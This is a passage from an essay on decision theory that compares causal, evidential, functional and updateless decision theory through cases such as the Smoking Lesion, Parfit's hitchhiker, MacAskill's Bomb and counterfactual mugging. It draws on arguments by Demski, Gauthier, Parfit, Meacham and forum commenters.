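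Demski uses the definition mainly to show when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. The standard example is the Smoking Lesion, where a lesion causes cancer and smoking does not. Yudkowsky and Soares give people with the lesion a 99% chance of cancer and everyone else a 1% chance. Suppose also that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer. An EDT agent who applies these figures to herself will choose not to smoke.

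Suppose we fill this world with CDT agents. They all smoke, with or without the lesion, so half of the smokers have it and 50% get cancer. Each agent is told that smoking is a sign of the lesion, but among agents like her it isn't. She must either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to her. Demski considers it unfair to describe a problem wrongly to an agent and still expect the right answer.

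Transparent Newcomb seems to have the same defect, since an agent may never see the box in the state the story describes. Demski still considers it well defined and proposes two conditions that might explain the difference. Both require the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, meaning that they match the true probabilities in the worlds the problem produces for the agent's procedure.

Under **observation calibration**, each call to the procedure comes with an observation, and the agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities given that observation. If the observation never occurs, the condition doesn't apply. Transparent Newcomb passes because an agent that always takes both boxes never really sees a full one, so the predictor's check can't make its beliefs wrong. The Smoking Lesion fails for CDT agents because they do face the choice, and their beliefs about smokers like themselves are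 false.

**Subjective-state calibration** counts every call to the procedure with a given set of beliefs, including calls that the predictor only imagines. Transparent Newcomb fails this test as written above, because the predictor may call the procedure with the belief that B is full when it isn't. Demski repairs this by having the imagined agent believe only that the box appears to be full, and giving it accurate probabilities about whether the appearance is real. A CDT agent might then one-box because it could be in the predictor's imagination, as in the simulation argument discussed earlier. But when a one-boxer plays, the same appearance occurs once in the predictor's imagination and once in reality, so the condition needs a rule for weighing the two, which Demski counts as a disadvantage.

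Calibration also changes what the Smoking Lesion shows about EDT. If an agent never smokes, there is no true probability of cancer given that it smokes. Demski suggests, among other things, letting every agent occasionally pick the wrong action by accident. If these accidents are unrelated to the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence of cancer, and a calibrated EDT agent will smoke for the extra $1,000.

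*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* argues that a UDT agent would choose the same act. For a lesion to make people smoke without changing what they want, it would have to write part of their code before they had any control over it. A UDT agent discards whatever the lesion wrote and chooses afresh, so the correlation disappears. One commenter thought it looked like cheating to change the problem to get the right answer. Demski's account offers a defence, because the correlation never held for agents whose code ignores the lesion.

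Others have defended EDT by arguing that an agent can notice its own craving to smoke. Smoking would then give it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knew itself this well could not face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also guide people who lack such self-knowledge. Demski replies that this makes sense for someone giving advice, but that a designer has no reason to build an agent with that flaw. Still, real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and Demski would give up calibration only for a more realistic account of how they learn.

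When comparing programs, we therefore can't count a problem against a program that could never be in it with accurate beliefs. Demski usually counts such a mismatch in the program's favour, and would compare two programs only on problems that are calibrated for both. This is reasonable for a designer, but it does little to help someone whose beliefs about herself are already wrong.

Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, but allows that the two conditions may be equally general. If we accept observation calibration and rank procedures by average utility, one-boxing ranks highest in Transparent Newcomb and paying ranks highest in counterfactual mugging. Demski takes this as evidence against treating questions about acts and policies as separate. UDT then identifies the best procedure for each calibrated problem, but no single procedure is best for all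 of them. The problem doesn't give the agent a prior, so the agent has to supply its own.

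## Moving from the best program to the right act

Suppose an agent could have chosen its program before any prediction, with full knowledge of the rules. The argument from the best program must still show that if a program was rational to choose, the act it prescribes is rational to perform. Philosophers have debated this step for decades, usually in terms of dispositions, intentions or plans.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

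The case of the driver who rescues only people he expects to pay him, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes the step easy to see. Suppose that the driver wants $1,000 once they reach town, and that the stranded woman values her life at $1,000,000 and doesn't care about honesty, gratitude or her reputation. Her possible losses are:

| | Driver takes her to town | Driver leaves her |
|---|---|---|
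| Program that pays in town | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Program that refuses in town | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A perfect predictor would take her if she had the paying program and leave her if she had the refusing one, so the programs would lose $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the driver is right about either kind of person with probability p, the expected losses are:

Paying program: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

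Refusing program: p × $1,000,000

The paying program loses less if p is above 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. Anyone who picked her program before the driver looked at her would pick one that pays.

Once she is in town, she knows she has survived and that the driver can't undo the rescue. Paying is no longer evidence about whether she will live, so an EDT agent keeps the money, as a CDT agent does. FDT and UDT agents pay. Unlike someone facing Newcomb's opaque box, the hitchhiker has no uncertainty left, so the disagreement can't be about the facts of her situation.

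### Predictors who reward irrationality

Two-boxers usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this reply in 1978, and David Lewis defended two-boxing in much the same way in 1981. On this view, the driver in the desert rewards people who would give away $1,000 for nothing. The hitchhiker then has a reason to be such a person, but giving the money away is still foolish.

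Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers this reply consistent but unsatisfying. The reply shows only that causal decision theorists can explain other people's wealth without changing their minds. Their opponents will answer that an act is rational if a predictor reliably rewards it in advance.

Gibbard and Harper's second reply was that EDT would also fail if decision theories were judged by how rich their followers get. When the boxes are transparent, even an EDT agent takes both, so she usually leaves with $1,000, while people who would take one box whatever they saw usually leave with $1 million.

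Frank Arntzenius added a case in 2008 where EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. As Meacham tells it, an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet on them costs less. She backs them every time and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

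An EDT agent choosing her program before the announcements would also back the Yankees. So the best program and the best act can differ under EDT as well as CDT, and a two-boxer can't remove this difference by pointing out that EDT agents also lose money.

### Gauthier's principle

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to close the gap with the principle that whether an act is rational depends on whether the disposition behind it is. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument of Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* is that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition, because this disposition brings the most utility one can get in practice. Gauthier then argues that once someone has the disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

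The first half depends on how well people can recognize each other's intentions. Gauthier thought that we are too "translucent" to hide our intentions reliably, so others will exclude anyone who would break an agreement whenever it benefited them. The second half adds the premise that the argument from the best program lacks, which is that a rational disposition makes the resulting act rational. If that is true, the hitchhiker should pay.

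*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) tests this principle with threats instead of promises. Two men are on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. The first tries to enslave the second by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The second becomes someone who ignores all threats, because that is his best chance of staying free. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his disposition, he will refuse to hand over the coconut and they will both die.

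Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational, but later changed his principle. Parfit distinguishes three versions. It is rational to act on a disposition if:

(A) you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better;

(B) you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better;

(C) you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better.

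Version B avoids the original problem, because the man can now see that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. But suppose that the disposition saved his life some time ago, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring it still did him more good than harm, so B makes it rational to refuse the coconut and die. Version C avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping a promise after the promise has done its work. Applied to the hitchhiker as well, the versions give these answers to whether acting on the disposition is rational:

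| Version | Hitchhiker pays in town | Man refuses the coconut | Man refuses, though the disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |

Gauthier needs a "yes" in the first column and a "no" in the other two, and none of these versions provides it.

Someone who compares policies can answer Parfit's case in a way that Gauthier can't. The driver rescued the hitchhiker because he foresaw that she would pay him in town, but nothing suggests that the man's earlier escape depended on how he would respond to the coconut threat. A policy lists each response separately, so it could include an exception for this threat. Parfit rules this out by supposing that only the unqualified disposition would have been as good for the man. That is plausible for people, who can't add exceptions to their habits at will, but less plausible for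 programs, so the case is less of a problem for someone choosing between programs.

The same answer works for what Parfit calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's principle implies that if it was rational to become insane, burning them is rational too, although it does no good. An FDT agent has no such reason to burn anything, because the robber responds only to the man's immunity to threats.

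### When a theory recommends its rival

Gauthier also needed an argument for the principle itself. According to Parfit, he began with the ordinary theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected outcome for the agent. He then argued that people would do better if they believed his own theory instead. It is therefore rational, on the self-interest theory, for them to believe Gauthier's, and he concluded from this that his theory was true.

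The philosopher Shelly Kagan found a flaw in this. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it.

Kagan's dilemma also applies if anyone uses Casper's claim that CDT would select FDT as an argument for FDT. If CDT is correct, FDT is wrong wherever the two disagree, and if CDT is incorrect, its selection of FDT is no evidence for FDT. Casper's claim can still count against CDT if the correct theory must approve of its own use. But Parfit thinks a good theory can accept that irrationality is sometimes beneficial.

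Gauthier later dropped this starting point and argued directly that his theory is better for us to believe. For that to show that the theory is true, useful beliefs about rationality would have to be true, and Gauthier himself denied that they must be. He had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

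Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. He assumed that it can be rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention may prevent an attack, and concluded that retaliating would then be rational if the attack came anyway. Lewis agreed that the intention can be rational but denied that this makes retaliating rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

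In Parfit's view, the policy doesn't require the actions. The intention or disposition brings the benefit, and the harmful act is an unwelcome side effect. We can want to have an intention or disposition that will lead to the act and still consider the act irrational.

This distinction is harder to apply to a fixed program. If the hitchhiker's code makes her pay in town, she can't have that code and keep the money. Parfit holds that people could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but their own desires or dispositions stopped them. He can therefore call paying irrational even if her code made it inevitable. A defender of FDT will reply that a driver who predicts perfectly never brings anyone to town who would follow the advice to keep the money. Both statements are true, but neither settles whether she should judge paying by its effects in town or by what it implies about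 the driver's decision.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a more limited defence. It argues that acting on an intention is never rational if the agent expects it to leave her life worse than if she had never formed the intention. The hitchhiker passes this test, because without the intention to pay she would have died in the desert. Someone whose threat has failed to deter an attack does not pass if retaliating would only add to the damage.

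### Acting as though one had been bound

Levinstein and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper and Meacham's 2010 paper among the forerunners of FDT. Meacham starts from a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals, so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ a unit of utility to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units.

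Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking one more gives her a little more apple and doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. She therefore takes every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could commit in advance to taking only the first hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her theory of choice. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general idea that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. By "binding", he means having extra options that lead straight to the result of a chosen plan, rather than having willpower.

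Meacham rejects the principle and proposes that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. On this view, Eve should stop after finitely many pieces and the hitchhiker should pay, even though neither bound herself to do so.

The rule still needs a theory for comparing the bindings. Suppose Newcomb's predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Meacham points out that a CDT agent would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, because no binding of hers could affect the forecast. So under a causal version of his rule, the agent should take both boxes in this case.

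A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposed a different causal rule, under which the right act is whatever CDT recommends building an agent to do. The imagined builder can act before the forecast, so the rule supports one-boxing. But the commenter admitted that the rule doesn't specify what the builder should know when building the agent.

Any such rule has to be convincing to someone who has already reached the later choice. Bermúdez (2010) describes a similar difficulty for "resolute choice", the practice of sticking to an earlier plan. He argues that resolute choice looks compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it can guide action. The hitchhiker can agree that her earlier self had good reason to want her to pay and still ask whether she has a reason to pay now.

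### Plans that can't rationally be carried out

It seems natural to require that any plan worth choosing be one the agent can rationally carry out. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* shows that one attractive version of CDT violates this requirement even when the agent learns nothing new about the world between her choices.

In his example, the agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent may take one box, take both or toss a coin to decide, and the predictor can foresee everything except how the coin lands. Before looking in the opaque box, the agent must then bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

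Suppose she could choose both steps at once. One-boxing and betting that the forecast was right would earn $125. But if she intended to do this, she would expect the box to be full, and it would then look better to two-box and bet that the forecast was wrong, which would earn $175. She can't settle on either plan. The only plan that still looks best once she expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong, which earns $75 on average.

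If she makes the choices one at a time, she can rationally one-box, because she expects to bet afterwards that the forecast was right. She then makes that bet and ends up with $125. Being able to choose the whole plan at once would cost her $50 on average, because the predictor also responds to that ability. Schwarz notes that a more permissive version of CDT avoids the conflict.

This complicates any rule that tells agents to follow the plan they would have chosen. The hitchhiker is a simpler case, because choosing a plan in the desert would help her. Her case also falls outside the ones Schwarz considers, because she learns between the desert and the town that the driver has rescued her. Still, a CDT agent could rationally choose in the desert to pay if rescued, but couldn't rationally carry out that plan in town.

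### The Bomb case

Most people find it easy to imagine paying the driver. MacAskill's Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, has a similar structure but makes following the best program much harder to accept. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

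Let L be the value of the agent's life in dollars. Someone choosing its program before the prediction would compare:

Program that takes Left: an expected loss of L/10²⁴

Program that takes Right: a certain loss of $100

The first program is better unless L is more than $10²⁶. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the expected loss from a program that takes Left is $10⁻¹⁷. But an agent that has already seen the bomb must choose between taking Right and losing $100, and taking Left and burning to death. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left.

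He thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the highest utility. He also thinks FDT's advice here is much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

Schwarz reaches a similar verdict on a less gruesome case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay demands a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The victim knows that nothing similar will happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz calls that insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot avoid it. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

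Defenders of FDT reply that Bomb shows only an extremely unlikely failure. One commenter, who worked at MIRI, compared MacAskill's objection to calling people stupid for boarding a plane that later crashed. Another, apparently Demski, compared the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. These comparisons support choosing the program that takes Left, but they don't show that the agent should now take Left. The agent can still avoid its loss by taking Right, while the passengers and the gambler can no longer avoid theirs.

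The MIRI commenter gave a better example, in which a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. The bettor receives $2 for winning and pays $1 for losing. Either side can back out after the toss, but the predictor pays only people who would pay if they lost. Someone who would pay gains ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would back out after losing, so the predictor never pays them. Following the principle can therefore leave people with less money, even when nobody's life is at stake. MacAskill can accept this, because he doesn't claim that following the principle always makes people richer.

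Several commenters pointed out that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who uses the principle against FDT in Bomb must therefore say that the hitchhiker should keep her money. Gauthier's later test separates the two cases, because paying leaves the hitchhiker better off than if she had never intended to pay, while taking Left leaves the agent in Bomb far worse off than if it had always intended to take Right. But the test differs from UDT in counterfactual mugging, where an agent who has seen heads would be worse off for having intended to pay and so would refuse.

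### What the simulation saw

MacAskill's description leaves out what the simulated agent saw. Suppose it saw no bomb in Left. A program could then take Left when it sees no bomb there and Right when it sees one. The predictor would almost always foresee Left and leave the bomb out, and if it made a rare mistake, the agent would lose only $100. One commenter noted that a UDT agent would choose this policy, so in this version it would take Right after seeing the bomb.

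If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the real agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. Taking Left might then prevent the bomb from being there in the real world. This gives the agent a reason to take Left only if it cares what happens to its counterpart. The commenter explained that UDT's utility function covers whole histories of the world and doesn't single out any one agent in them as "me". Someone who cared only about herself would choose Right, since a simulation would end either way and a real person would burn if she took Left. The commenter thought people might well have such selfish preferences, but that designers needn't give them to an AI.

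Another commenter suspected that the bomb example relies on people's trouble with tiny risks. Many people would refuse $100 to press a button with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they accept greater risks every day. Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine would remove that distraction, but MacAskill's objection would remain, because the agent would still be certain to lose $1,000 by taking one box and $100 by taking the other.

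In a comment on MacAskill's draft, Demski defended FDT as maximizing expected utility under the decision problem's prior. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but tastes both and prefers hummus. He argued that judging by the prior would have her choose avocado anyway. The reply, apparently also from Demski, was that a policy can respond to what the agent learns, so even under the prior, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

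That answers the sandwich objection, because what she learns affects only her own choice of lunch. In Bomb, the predictor has also responded to what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, so the response that is best according to the prior can differ from the one that is best given what the agent sees. Defending FDT by appealing to the prior then assumes that the agent should still choose according to the prior.

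### Different theories for different questions

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate everything, a view he calls global CDT. The right act, disposition, character or decision procedure is the one with the best expected effects. The hitchhiker should therefore be the sort of person who pays, but she should keep the money when she gets to town. MacAskill doesn't see this as a contradiction, because the first verdict is about her disposition and the second is about her act, and a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

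MacAskill says that the standard that makes an act right may differ from the procedure a person should use to choose acts. He compares this with chess, where a player wins by checkmating the opponent's king but should also follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as looking for the best procedure and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. If so, FDT isn't a direct rival to CDT and EDT, which judge the acts themselves. He adds that no standard theory would be the best procedure for a real person, who couldn't do the calculations all the time.

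Demski attributes similar views to Daniel Herrmann and Cole Wyeth. As Demski understands Herrmann, UDT is a theory of which policy is best, while CDT and EDT are theories of which act is best, so their answers needn't conflict. Wyeth thinks theories of action, policy and agents should be distinct fields.

This settles much of the dispute. It explains how a CDT designer can build a robot that pays and still think that paying is a mistake. But the hitchhiker still has to either pay or keep the money, even though the two theories answer different questions.

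A commenter on MacAskill's post, apparently Demski, sharpened this problem by suggesting that a global theory can also evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. Under global CDT, the best output in Bomb is Left, because that output also shaped the forecast, while the best act is Right. Yet in Bomb, producing the output "Left" is taking the left box. MacAskill can reasonably say that the verdict on acts should guide the agent, but the distinction between the questions doesn't justify giving priority to the one about acts.

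### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski's reply to the different-questions view starts by ranking whole procedures by their average performance, which removes the need for separate standards for acts and policies. A causal decision theorist can accept this ranking and still deny that it answers her question. She wants to know what to do after the rescue, but the average covers everything that might have happened, including cases where the driver leaves her to die.

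Demski also argues from what makes something a single agent. The parts of an animal generally work together. A shark's skin helps it swim, for example, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions should likewise share a purpose, and good advice shouldn't make them work against each other. This makes it doubtful that policies and acts belong to separate subjects, because a policy is a set of related decisions by one agent.

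One test Demski suggests for infighting is whether another procedure would be better from the standpoint of some of the agent's decisions and worse from none. Two copies that defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma fail this test, because both would prefer mutual cooperation. The hitchhiker makes only one decision, in town, where refusing to pay the driver leaves her $1,000 better off. So the test doesn't count against refusing unless we also consider what she wanted in the desert, where she had nothing to decide.

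Demski suggests another way to make the idea precise besides this test, but hasn't fully worked it out. In this version, an agent can be uncertain about what it should care about, and new observations can settle this. Such an agent might refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because it wants money in the real world, not in a world where the coin landed the other way. It could take Right in Bomb for the same reason. An agent whose concern for all the possible worlds is already settled would pay in counterfactual mugging and take Left in Bomb. Demski's appeal to shared purpose is therefore compatible with both choices, depending on the purpose of the agent's decisions.

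## Why a choice that never took place should count

Anyone who picks a program for counterfactual mugging before the toss, knowing only that the coin is fair, will pick one that pays Omega. But suppose that nobody picked one. An agent first hears of the game when Omega tells it that the coin has landed heads and asks for $100. The agent never promised to pay, and it knows that no outside chooser exists. Paying will leave it $100 poorer and change nothing else. Why should a choice that nobody made give it a reason to pay?

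### The coin has already landed

The forum writer Chris Leong pressed this question in December 2019. He leaned towards paying, but he wanted a justification that would convince someone who didn't already agree. Such a person can accept that refusing would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed tails, but think this is irrelevant because it landed heads. Leong pointed out that repeating the point about the $10,000 doesn't answer her.

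An agent that was never warned about the game made no commitment to pay, so it needs a reason to act as though it had, even if it would have committed when warned. In Newcomb's problem, the player has such a reason. If she takes one box, as if she had committed to it, then she was in effect committed all along, because the predictor foresaw her choice and filled the box. But an agent that has seen heads would rather turn out never to have been committed, and it can bring that about by refusing to pay.

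LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* uses Abram Demski's terms for this difference. In an "all-upside" case, such as Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker, following the earlier plan leaves the agent itself better off. In a "mixed-upside" case, the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside. The agent that pays doesn't even believe that the version of itself with the $10,000 exists.

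CDT and EDT agents both refuse Omega when it asks, although beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and compares it to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone weights the near future so heavily that she plans to save money next month but spends it when the month comes. But the spender changes her mind without learning anything, while the agent has learned how the coin landed. Some philosophers also hold that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on her state at that time, so a conflict with an earlier plan isn't in itself a fault.

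An early commenter on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* replied that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens. Another objected that this was a good reason before the toss, when both results were possible, but that the coin has now landed and the game will never be repeated. A third gave a more familiar case, in which a company brings its last two lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000, to your house while you are out. Your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, and it loses. Most who answered thought you should pay him back.

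Bob's case is easier, though, because you will go on living next door to him and may want similar favours in future. Bob is also actually $100 poorer. And as one commenter noticed, nothing in the story implies that he would hand over a winning ticket only if you would have repaid him for a losing one.

According to the wiki entry, Yudkowsky argued that most people would pay Omega if it were a regular part of their surroundings and often made such offers. Even a CDT agent can then have a reason to pay, because paying now may improve its chance of getting $10,000 next time. This doesn't settle whether an agent should pay when the offer is made only once.

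Larger stakes make it harder to accept that the agent should comply. Leong asked what the agent should do if Omega wanted to cut off its hand, but would have saved its life had the coin landed the other way. In the discussion of Nesov's post, someone imagined Omega asking for the murder of 15 people. One reply was that an agent that seems to face such a request has more likely gone insane, which another commenter called a dodge. A sound argument for paying the $100 should also apply to giving up the hand, provided the reward for the other coin result is large enough. Many people may be willing to pay partly because $100 is a small sum.

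### Judging ways of deciding in advance

Demski answered Leong by asking what decision theory is for. People who think about it are partly settling how they will decide later. For someone comparing theories today, the coin could still land either way, and she expects to do better on average if she later pays. Demski therefore counts it against a theory if its followers would want to commit to one act but would then do another.

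She might still change her mind after the coin lands. Demski asked which principles would lead her to change it, since she must now consider those principles mistaken. New information can change what she does, but her plan can already cover that information. Someone who sets out for the grocery store and learns that it is closed should go home. But she shouldn't plan to go even if the store is closed, and then turn back when she learns that it is. Demski thinks a CDT agent does something similar, because before the flip it wants its future self to pay after heads, but once the coin lands heads it thinks it should refuse.

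This looked circular to Leong. Demski argued that branches that didn't happen should count because agents who count them do better on average, but that average already includes those branches. Someone who has seen heads and cares only about what is real will leave out the tails branch, and will then conclude that they are $100 better off refusing to pay.

Demski replied that the person taking the average is thinking about the game today and has no result to leave out. She can start as an ordinary agent that updates on what it learns and still conclude that her future self should pay. Demski thought the opposing argument was the circular one, because an EDT agent that asks which theory will look best from inside each future situation will answer EDT, and followers of any other theory could defend theirs in the same way. Demski's argument does depend on the empirical claim that people do decision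 theory ahead of time. Demski accepted that it would fail if the purpose of decision theory were to help with a decision someone already faces.

Leong accepted deciding now to pay in future games. He asked about an agent that first considers the matter after the toss, and said that defining decision theory as advance planning doesn't help that agent. Demski replied that no such agent appears from nowhere. Evolution or a builder has shaped it, and in principle we can't separate that shaping from planning ahead. A truly new agent would have learned nothing about how to reason, so no particular behaviour in its first and only game would be unreasonable.

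Demski therefore allowed that an agent may refuse a few times before it learns better, as a hedge while evidence is still coming in. It may also be sensible to refuse in a game that depends on the first digit of π, because hardly anyone can treat that digit as unknown. Only an agent that refused forever would clearly be making a mistake. Leong remarked that when the game happens once, this sounds very much like saying that refusing is reasonable.

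I think Leong is right about that, and the appeal to evolution and builders doesn't fill the gap.

Evolution never selected among policies for dealing with Omega, and a builder may have had aims that the agent doesn't share. Demski also noted that an updateless agent will refuse to pay if whoever made it already knew how the coin had landed. So an agent's origins can explain which games it pays in, but they don't show that an agent with a different history ought to pay.

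### An agent that may be a simulation

The simulation argument for one-boxing also works here, and it means the agent has something to gain in the real world by paying. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent being told "heads" and asked for $100, an agent that hears this can't be sure the coin really landed heads.

Let s again be the probability that the agent is the simulation, and suppose it cares only about the real agent's money. Paying is better when

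s × $10,000 > (1 − s) × $100

which holds if s is above 1/101. If Omega runs one simulation on tails and none on heads, the two possibilities are equally likely, and paying has an expected gain of $4,950. That is the figure an outside chooser would reach before the toss, but here a CDT agent can reach it after hearing "heads", without any imagined choice.

The two calculations don't always agree. One forum commenter considered a game in which Omega asks for $101 on heads and pays only $100 on tails. Judged before the toss, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on tails and pays only if both agree to hand over the money. An agent that counts every simulated or real request equally will think it has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation. If it expects the other simulation to pay, its expected gain from paying is ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33. It will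 therefore accept a bet that nobody choosing for it in advance would have accepted. The simulation argument needs its own account of how to weigh copies, and its result depends on how many simulations Omega runs.

In a stranger example, Omega predicts without simulating anyone, but if the coin lands tails, a penniless friend called Bill creates a copy of the agent and makes it experience being asked for the money. This gives a CDT agent no new reason to pay, because nothing the copy does affects Omega. It does give an EDT agent one, because the agent can no longer rule out that the coin landed tails, and its willingness to pay is a sign that Omega has paid out. It seems odd that Bill's copying should make this difference.

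Omega doesn't have to simulate anyone, since it might work out the answer by studying the agent's code. Nesov also stipulated that paying changes nothing else in reality. If an agent is sure it is real, the possibility of being a simulation gives it no reason to pay, so this argument replaces the puzzle with an easier one.

### Caring about the branch that didn't happen

Perhaps the agent cares about what happens on tails, even though the coin landed heads. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Julian Stastny, 2023) lists intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds as one possible motive. An agent with such preferences has an ordinary reason to pay, because it gives up a little in one world for a large gain in another it also values.

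The agent doesn't have to value the two branches equally. Suppose it gives the real branch a weight of 1 and the branch that didn't happen a weight of w. Paying is better if w × $10,000 is more than $100, so any weight above 1% is enough. If Omega asked for $5,000, the weight would have to be above 50%.

Leong objected that we can just as easily imagine an agent that doesn't care about such branches. If we can imagine an agent that enjoys being hit on the head with a hammer, we can surely imagine one that wants money only in the real world. If paying is right only for agents that care about these branches, the best-program argument gives other agents no reason to pay.

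Uncertainty about whether the tails branch matters can have the same effect as giving it a small weight. An agent that sees a 1 in 50 chance that the branch matters as much as the real one would value the $10,000 at $200, and would pay. Leong accepted this as practical advice, but it doesn't show whether the branch matters.

Scott Alexander compares the puzzle to charity. In a passage quoted in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), a poor man tells a rich man that he would have given the rich man money if their positions had been reversed, provided the rich man would have done the same for him. Alexander thinks this comes close to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. But the rich man's gift helps a real poor man, while nobody benefits when an agent pays Omega after heads, so someone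 can favour charity and still keep the $100.

A 2010 forum post suggested three ways a UDT agent might understand its decision to pay. In the first, the agent treats all possible worlds as equally real and acts in all of them at once. In the second, it believes that only one world is actual but still cares about the others. The author preferred the third, in which the agent is a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules instead of results. It cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is right, meaning that the act scores highest under a fixed rule its builder installed. The rule still uses the builder's old probabilities, but the agent no longer treats them as beliefs about what might be true.

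This agent pays $100 and loses nothing it values. The post illustrates this with a "true" counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for utility instead of money. The agent can't comply, because all it wants is to do what scores highest under its rule, and whatever it does will meet that condition.

The reading removes the need to care about unreal worlds, but it doesn't show that the rule is good. If the builder had installed a rule that favours refusing, the agent would keep its $100 and be just as satisfied. The builder had a reason to prefer the paying rule, since she expected to benefit on average from whatever the agent earned. An agent that asks why it should keep obeying the rule is asking Leong's question again. The author offered the reading only as a way to imagine what a UDT agent is thinking, and didn't claim that it justifies UDT.

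### One general commitment

People could commit themselves now instead of arguing about what an uncommitted agent should do. A proposal published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 recommends a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It presents this as separate from decision theory. On this view, paying Omega may be irrational, and the person who pays does so out of loyalty to her earlier self. The author compares the commitment to resolving in the evening to get up early, which can get someone out of bed even when she no longer feels like it.

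In the author's version of the Bomb case, someone who has made the commitment sees the bomb, panics, reaches for the safe box and can't bring herself to take it. This scene makes her choice easier to understand, but the author says it is an empirical question whether real people could act this way.

The author calls the commitment tautologically good, but that is true only of future games. A commitment that would have been good to make earlier can be bad to make now. For example, a favourable bet on a coin is worth agreeing to before the toss, but not once you know you have lost.

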